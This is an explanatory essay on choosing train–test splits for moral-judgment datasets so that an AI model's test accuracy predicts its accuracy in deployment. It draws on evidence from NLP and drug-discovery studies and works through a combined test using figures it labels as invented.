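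The network did worse than the additive models on small samples and overtook them only when it had a lot of data. For a collection like the panel's, with 1,200 cases, a simple sum might therefore predict better on average even if the panel's reasoning isn't additive. The data also show the risk of testing on a single combination. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants supposedly killed four humans to save a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% sacrificed the humans. If a researcher had held out only the first dilemma, a sensible system would have failed the test.

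Written scenarios are closer to an assistant's work. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments from 101 people on 300 scenarios about six actions, such as stealing, euthanasia and lying for self-interest. Each action has 50 variants, although an appendix describes a smaller set with ten variants per action. Participants answered "blame", "support" or "neutral". The researchers' system groups the variants of an action by how people judged them. A language model then lists features of each group, such as "urgent need" or "food for family", and the system learns a weight for each feature.

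The system predicted the majority judgment for about 60% of scenarios, while language models asked directly averaged about 30%. That average is low partly because the two smaller models often failed to give a valid answer. The largest model, Qwen, always gave one, and it scored 44% to 46% by itself and 57% to 63% as part of the system.

Morlat and colleagues used 25-fold cross-validation, holding out two scenarios at a time without choosing which combinations to hold out. With 25 features for 50 scenarios, most combinations probably occur only once, so a held-out scenario will usually have a new one. But some features, such as "fruit from stall" and "laptops to sell", are so specific that they may describe only one scenario. Holding out that scenario also removes the feature from training, so the scenario tests a new factor rather than a new combination of familiar ones. According to the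 paper, the language model chose features from the groups before cross-validation. Unless the researchers repeated this step for every fold, the held-out scenarios and their judgments influenced which features the system used.

The norms in NORMBANK are coded by setting, role, attributes and behaviour, so that drinking coffee in a café is expected of a customer but not of a working barista. This split also doesn't keep combinations of factors in the test set out of training. Ziems and colleagues count 57,417 unique situations in training, 8,573 in validation and 8,674 in the test set. The total is about 4,400 more than the 70,215 in the whole collection, so some situations must occur in more than one part. Delphi's builders deliberately tested the effect of context by adding it to simple acts, but they didn't keep particular combinations of factors out of the training data.

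The Moral Machine has enough decisions for a proper test. Researchers could hold out every dilemma in which children cross illegally and train on the rest, balancing the frequencies of children and illegal crossings as in the panel's second split. The training data would show how people value children who cross legally and how they penalise adults who cross illegally, but not how far they excuse children for crossing illegally. A network trained only on these decisions would have no basis for predicting this. A language model's training text might already have included the idea that children are less responsible for what they do.

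## Which split comes closest to the cases a deployed AI will face

Researchers can check how well a split forecasts performance by testing the same kind of system on separately collected data. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) did this in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* for seven language tasks, including labelling parts of speech, writing headlines and predicting emojis in tweets. The new data was text that users would expect the system to handle, such as tweets from the day after the training data ended or headlines from a later year. They compared random splits with two harder kinds. The "heuristic" split puts the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set. The "adversarial" split picks one example at random and puts its nearest neighbours in the test set, so the test examples form a cluster unlike the rest.

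The table gives the results for six of the tasks as error reductions. If $p_b$ is the score of a simple baseline and $p_s$ is the system's score, the error reduction is $(p_s - p_b)/(1 - p_b)$. It is 0 if the system scores the same as the baseline and 1 if it makes no errors.

| Task | Random | Heuristic | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
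| Tell which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Tell whether two words are swapped | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Write headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predict emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classify news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, including estimating how much correction a translation needs. Heuristic splits overestimated it on five tasks and adversarial splits on four, so even a deliberately hard split can be easier than real use.

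The mean squared difference from results on the new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for heuristic splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend several independent test sets or, failing that, several biased splits. But two tasks about words in a sentence account for almost nine tenths of the random splits' total squared difference, possibly because their training and new sentences came from different collections of books. On the other five tasks, random and adversarial splits were about equally accurate, with a typical error of 0.07, and heuristic splits were worse.

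Random splits could also lead researchers to choose the wrong system. The part-of-speech tagger scored 0.962 on random splits with its final layer and 0.952 without it. On the new sample, it did better without that layer, scoring 0.930 rather than 0.927.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, favoured random splits. They tested four models on dividing words into meaningful parts, such as *avocados* into *avocado* and *s*, in 19 languages. They set aside between 10% and 50% of each language's words as a new sample, then split the remaining words randomly or adversarially.

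When Liu and Dorr drew the new sample at random, random splits predicted the score almost exactly, while adversarial splits gave estimates about five points too low on average. When they made the new sample as different as possible from the remaining words, both kinds of split overestimated the score, random splits by 0.15 and adversarial ones by 0.09. The result for random samples is nearly guaranteed, because words drawn at random from a list are exchangeable with the words left on it. Liu and Dorr acknowledge that they had no data from another domain, so their "new" words came from the same lists.

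They also found that models trained on the random splits did better on the new words, however those words were chosen. An adversarial split makes the test informative by keeping a cluster of unusual words out of training, but the model is worse because it never learns from them. A developer who measures a system with a hard split should therefore train the final version on all the data.

### Later compounds in drug discovery

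Chemists train models to predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it will act on a target, such as a protein. Their data have the same problem as the panel's, because chemists make many small variations on one molecule. The compounds that chemists make next also give them a natural supply of new cases.

Sheridan (2013) compared three ways of choosing test compounds with true prospective prediction, in which the model predicts values for compounds before anyone measures them. Random selection overestimated R², leaving out whole classes of related compounds underestimated it, and splitting by time came closest. Sheridan recommends time splits as a standard in addition to random ones.

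Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, explain why splitting by time works in this field. In a drug project, chemists design later compounds using what they learned from earlier ones, so the later compounds are neither random draws nor unrelated to the training data. The researchers compared splits on 138 Novartis drug projects that lasted 5.7 years on average. Compared with time splits, random splits generally overestimated model performance. Tests on the compounds with the fewest close relatives usually underestimated it, but overestimated it in some projects.

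A newer study, *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* (Almendra and Falcao, 2026), separates the effect of similarity between test and training compounds from the effect of their dates. It used 14 public datasets with 43,573 compounds in all. Almendra and Falcao trained models on a random 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, with and without the compounds that closely resembled one in training. They then repeated this with the latest compounds as the test set. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification.

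| Test compounds | Average score | Similarity to nearest training compound |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random, close relatives removed | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Latest | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Latest, close relatives removed | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Removing the same number of compounds at random gave a score of 0.73, which suggests that the smaller test set didn't cause the drop from 0.72 to 0.48.

Almendra and Falcao conclude that structural novelty alone doesn't explain the low score on later compounds, but their similarity figures weaken this conclusion. The later compounds were much less similar to the training data than the random ones that survived the filter, so distance could explain part of the drop from 0.48 to 0.19. Comparing random and later compounds at the same distance from the training data would show how much of the drop it explains.

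By their counts, the filter for relatives removed about 86% of the random test compounds but only 9% of the latest ones. Removing relatives after splitting by date therefore changed little here, but it could remove almost everything in the panel's collection, where families can span several years.

*De Novo Prediction of Drug Targets and Candidates* trained methods on a June 2018 release of the same public database and used a later release to test them on compounds published afterwards. The median area under the precision-recall curve was 0.10, compared with 0.37 in ten-fold cross-validation and 0.60 in leave-one-out cross-validation. This measure also depends on how common true interactions are in the test set, so harder cases may not explain the whole drop.

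Drops this large may not occur in every system. According to Landrum and colleagues, public data combine publications from different research groups, so later compounds aren't linked to earlier ones as they are within a single project. The same distinction applies to moral cases. A housing office's requests next year will probably resemble this year's, but a general assistant may gain users in a country or profession that the panel never considered.

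### What each split assumes about deployment

A random split gives the right answer if users' requests come from the same source as the panel's cases and contain the same share of rewordings. Landrum and colleagues describe similar conditions in routine laboratory tests, like those for solubility, that companies run for many projects at once. The results show no pronounced trend over time, so a random split is a more reasonable model of future data.

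The organisers can test the premise by mixing real requests with panel cases and training a simple program to tell them apart. If it succeeds easily, the sources differ, but they may still differ in ways that matter even if it fails. Such a program told apart two parts of the part-of-speech data used by Søgaard and colleagues with 64% accuracy, and told one of those parts from the new sample with 69%. Although the accuracies differed by only five points, the tagger's remaining error, relative to the baseline, nearly doubled on the new sample.

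Grouped splits suit a system that mostly handles new situations of familiar kinds. To check this, people can sample requests, find the panel case closest to each, and judge whether the panel's verdict on that case also applies to the request. If it does for 60% of requests, a test that excludes cases with close relatives in the training set represents only the other 40%. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* makes the same point about molecules, noting that a split by similarity can be too strict if people will use the model on the families it was trained on. Larger groups add another risk, because holding out a whole block can force the model to extrapolate when its users never intended it to, as Roberts (2017) describes for ecological data. If the panel has judged 200 requests for medical records, holding out all of them tests how the model handles such requests without any examples,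 a situation the deployed system won't be in.

A temporal split predicts performance after deployment only if the next period differs from the training period in roughly the way the test period did. Results from several past cut-offs give some evidence about this. If accuracy fell by four to six points after each one, a similar fall next year is a reasonable forecast, whereas falls of one, twelve and three points would justify much less confidence. The later cases must also come from users. If the organisers wrote the 2025 cases themselves, differences from earlier cases would reflect changes in what the organisers imagined.

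Deploying an AI can also change the requests it receives. A man who fails to get a tenant's address by claiming to be her brother may use what he learned from the refusal to try again as a worried neighbour, much as chemists in a drug project design later compounds in response to earlier results. Cases collected before the launch don't include such requests, however they are split, unless some were written by people trying to get around an earlier system.

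A compositional split tests combinations of factors that the panel hasn't judged, on the assumption that users will present such combinations. Labeling the factors in a sample of requests shows how often they do. If 3% of requests have an unseen combination, the score on such combinations applies to only that 3%. The score may still matter if those requests are the dangerous ones.

Many datasets lack the dates needed for a time split. *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024) reports that this is true of most common chemical benchmarks, and that no method for approximating a time split has gained wide acceptance. The method in *SIMPD* measures how later compounds differed from earlier ones in the Novartis projects. The later compounds tended to be larger and harder to make, for instance, and to resemble one another more than the earlier compounds. A search program then looks for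 a split of an undated dataset that reproduces these differences. Scores on the resulting splits were usually still too high, but they were closer to scores on real time splits than scores on random splits were.

The panel's organisers could try this if they had one dated collection of requests to learn the differences from. They would have to assume that requests to a school change in the same way as requests to a housing office, which is less plausible than assuming the same of drug projects within one company.

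Dhar and colleagues conclude from their review that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For an assistant open to the public, a temporal split is the best starting point of the four if the later cases are real requests, because users then determine the mix of new and familiar cases. But it doesn't identify which kinds of novelty cause the errors. The table shows which kinds of novelty each split puts in the test.

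| What is new | Random split | Grouped split, by family | Temporal split | Compositional split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, often with little else | Yes, along with a new situation | Yes | Yes, but relatives may be in training |
| Instance of a known type | Only in cases without relatives | Yes | Usually, if relatives are removed | Yes, if families stay together |
| Combination of known factors | By accident | By accident | If users bring new ones | Yes, the chosen ones |
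| Factor | Rarely | By accident | If one appears after the cut-off | No |
| Verdict | No | No | Only if the verdicts are recent too | No |

### A combined test

To combine the splits, the organisers can choose cases by date and then sort them by kind of novelty. Suppose they want to test the assistant on requests sent to housing offices, schools and clinics in 2025. The procedure has five steps, and the figures in them are invented.

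1. Cut by date. They train the system on verdicts up to the end of 2024 and draw 600 requests at random from 2025. If possible, the requests should also be later than the language model's training text.
2. Separate the families that cross the cut-off. Any 2025 request that only rewords a training case goes into a group of its own.
3. Sort the rest. Two people code each request for its factors. A request with a relevant factor that no training case has is in the "new factor" group, and one with familiar factors in an unseen combination is in the "new combination" group. The others are new instances of known types.
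4. Have the panel judge 60 requests from each group and report the system's accuracy on each separately.
5. Weight the accuracies by the share of each group in expected use.

Any of these requests might have received a different verdict two years earlier, so changed verdicts don't form a fifth group. The organisers have to measure these changes by asking the panel to judge old cases again.

Suppose the results are as follows.

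| Group | Accuracy | Share of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording only | 0.95 | 30% | 0.285 |
| New instance | 0.80 | 40% | 0.320 |
| New combination | 0.60 | 20% | 0.120 |
| New factor | 0.50 | 10% | 0.050 |
| All requests | | 100% | 0.775 |

The total uses the earlier formula for deployment accuracy, but with groups instead of single tasks, where $a_k$ is the accuracy on group $k$ and $w_k$ is that group's share. The same trained system handles every group, so the accuracies differ only because the requests differ. Almendra and Falcao likewise kept the training data fixed when they removed relatives from their test sets, so that only the change in test cases could affect accuracy.

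With 60 independent requests in each group, the standard error of the overall estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{60}},$$

or about 2.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of 240 requests would have a standard error of 2.7 points, so sorting hardly improves the overall figure. Its advantage is in the rare groups. A random sample would contain only about 24 requests with a new factor, and the accuracy on them would have a standard error of ten points instead of six and a half.

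Reporting results for each group separately also helps people with a different mix of requests. A clinic that seldom receives rewordings, for example, can give that group less weight. *Validation in prediction research* (2018), a paper on medical prediction, similarly argues that researchers with large samples should study how performance varies between settings.

### When the weights are wrong

Random error in the 2025 weights, which were estimated from 600 requests, adds only about half a point to the uncertainty. A bigger danger is that the mix of requests may be different in deployment, so the table applies other weights to the same four accuracies.

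| New wording | New instance | New combination | New factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 84.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 77.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 73.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 64.5% |

Moving 10% of requests from one group to another changes the estimate by a tenth of the difference between the groups' accuracies. Here the largest change is 0.1 × (95 − 50) = 4.5 points, for a move from rewordings to new factors. If the developer is confident that no more than a fifth of requests are in the wrong group, grouping errors can't change the estimate by more than nine points. The developer should report that range instead of relying on one set of weights.

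The weights can also determine which system looks better. Suppose a rival scores 0.90, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.62 on the four groups. With the original weights, it averages 78.4%, above the first system's 77.5%. With half of all requests in the rewording group, as in the first row of the table, it averages 82.4%, below the first system's 84.0%. If the developer doesn't know which mix to expect, the rival may be the safer choice because its accuracy varies less between groups.

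Weighting of this kind doesn't account for how much harm each error does. A wrong refusal may leave a tenant unwarned, and a wrong disclosure may lead a violent man to her home. An accuracy of 50% on requests with new factors may be tolerable if most of them are harmless curiosities, but not if new factors tend to appear when somebody is trying to deceive the system. The organisers should therefore report wrong disclosures and wrong refusals separately within each group.

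### Who supplies verdicts for unseen cases

A genuinely new case has no verdict until somebody judges it. The organisers can bring back the panel or recruit another one in the same way, but members should not see the system's answer before judging, because it might influence them. Recording the system's answers before the panel meets prevents the developer from adjusting the system to the new verdicts.

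The panel's verdict on a new case depends partly on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of the people the organisers recruit from would disclose an address in some case, and the panel has eleven members who vote independently. The majority will favour disclosure about 75% of the time, so two such panels will agree about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If 90% would disclose it, two panels will almost always agree.

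If a third of the test cases divide people 60 to 40 and the rest divide them 90 to 10, two panels will agree on about 88% of the cases. A system that always predicted the population's majority view would match a panel on about 92%, because its predictions would have no sampling error. So a score of 90% would be close to the best possible, although it would look like one error in ten. It would also be higher than the agreement between two panels, but that wouldn't mean the system judges better than people do.

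The organisers can estimate the agreement by having a second panel judge the same cases. Agreement will probably be lower for newer kinds of case, as in these invented results.

| Group | System matches first panel | Second panel matches first panel | Share of the second panel's lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording only | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| New instance | 80% | 93% | 70% |
| New combination | 60% | 78% | 36% |
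| New factor | 50% | 60% | 0% |

The last column divides the system's gain over guessing by the second panel's, assuming that guessing is right half the time. For new combinations, this is (60 − 50)/(78 − 50), or 36%. On new factors, the system does no better than guessing, so it has carried over nothing useful from its training. It trails the second panel by only ten points there, less than on new combinations or new instances, because the panel itself beats guessing by only ten points. The two panels also agree too little on these cases for verdicts from a panel of eleven to be reliable training data, which limits what the developer can do to improve the system. A larger panel might help.

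In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar question the use of a single correct verdict more fundamentally. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, and that different ways of combining their judgments produce different "truths". They think a system should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them, treat similar cases alike and, when it makes mistakes, make reasonable ones.

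The organisers could use the panel's votes to set a range of acceptable answers, passing any verdict that at least 30% of members supported. If a case divided the panel 55 to 45, either answer would pass. This avoids penalising a system for siding with a large minority, but it could also hide a bias. For example, a system could decide every close case in favour of companies and against tenants without losing marks. The organisers should therefore also record which side the system favours when more than one verdict is acceptable.

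Vote shares are also a poor measure of reasonableness because a large minority can hold an unreasonable view. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to examine justifications too, and note that 33 of the 69 papers asked for them. None investigated whether a model's stated justification actually produced its verdict.

Fresh panels are expensive, so labels from a language model are tempting. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that labels moral cases without human supervision. It looks for labels that fit together according to the model itself. Models fine-tuned on these labels did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human labels. The tests used the Norm Bank, ETHICS and a third dataset.

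This is evidence about training labels, and Alizadeh and colleagues could obtain it only because people had already labelled the test cases. If a model also supplied the test verdicts, the score would measure agreement between models. The Norm Bank and ETHICS have been public for years, so some of the apparent moral knowledge may come from exposure to these datasets. The method is also least likely to replace a panel on cases where its members would make unusual judgments.

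Models can still reduce the cost with less risk. Several models could answer all 600 requests, and the panel could then judge a larger share of those on which the models disagree. The organisers would need to record each request's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Otherwise the test would overrepresent difficult cases, as a hand-picked set of hard questions does.

### Recent evidence on language models

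*MoralReason* tests whether a model trained on one set of scenarios will apply a chosen moral framework to others. The study used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train both the model's reasoning and its decisions. The dataset has 680 scenarios. On those not used in training, the score for agreement with the framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties and rules.

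These gains are large, but a framework gives the model more information than a collection of verdicts does. A utilitarian answer to a new scenario often follows from the expected consequences, and a language model was probably trained on thousands of pages about how utilitarians reason. No such literature exists for the panel, so a system that applies a famous theory consistently may still fail to infer the panel's views from 900 rulings. The test scenarios also only had to be absent from the training set, so the gains don't show how the model would do on a specific kind of novelty, such as a new combination of factors.

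Unlike real requests, most test cases are also artificial or staged. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 37 of the 69 papers used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday scenarios, and only 14 used cases found in real life. Nearly all the papers presented cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details. The researchers compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Only three papers tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

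A user who wants a tenant's address may write four paragraphs about parking, a dead cat and a delayed repair, and mention the man at the door in half a sentence. A test that summarises the case as "a neighbour reports a serious threat" removes the difficulty of noticing the threat. All four splits have this fault if they divide a collection of such summaries. The system may also need to ask who the user is before deciding, and a test that accepts only "disclose" or "withhold" would count that question as an error.

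Irrelevant material can distort a model's judgment even when the important facts are easy to find. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 emotionally charged images and narratives with no moral bearing on the case and inserted them into existing moral benchmarks. These distractors could shift language models' judgments by over 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios, though the average effect may be smaller. Irrelevant circumstances such as noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls also affect human judgments, so the panel's verdicts may be somewhat unstable for the same reason.

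The organisers can measure both problems by testing the system on each request in its original form and as a short summary. If the system matches the panel on 85% of summaries and 72% of originals, the clutter or the difficulty of finding the relevant facts lowers agreement by 13 points. At least part of the panel should read the originals, because a summary might leave out a detail that would have changed the panel's verdict.

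After the launch, the developer can, with users' permission, draw a random sample of the requests the assistant receives, remove names, and ask the panel to judge them. The developer doesn't have to assume weights, because each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as in use. The sample also includes requests from people who have learned from earlier refusals. With 240 unrelated requests, the standard error would again be about 2.7 points.

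This would also allow the comparison that Søgaard and colleagues made for language tasks. Before the launch, the developer records the forecasts from a random split, a grouped split and the combined test, then compares them with the accuracy on the first sample from use. If the forecasts were 94%, 81% and 77.5% and the actual result is 76%, the combined test was the closest, though the grouped split's forecast is also less than two standard errors from the result. Samples from several later quarters would make it clearer which split is closest. The panel's staff can sort the new requests into the same four groups, so these samples would also show whether the error came from the weights or from the accuracies within the groups. If the share of requests with new factors has doubled, the developer can update the weights, but if accuracy on familiar types has fallen, the system needs new verdicts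 to learn from.
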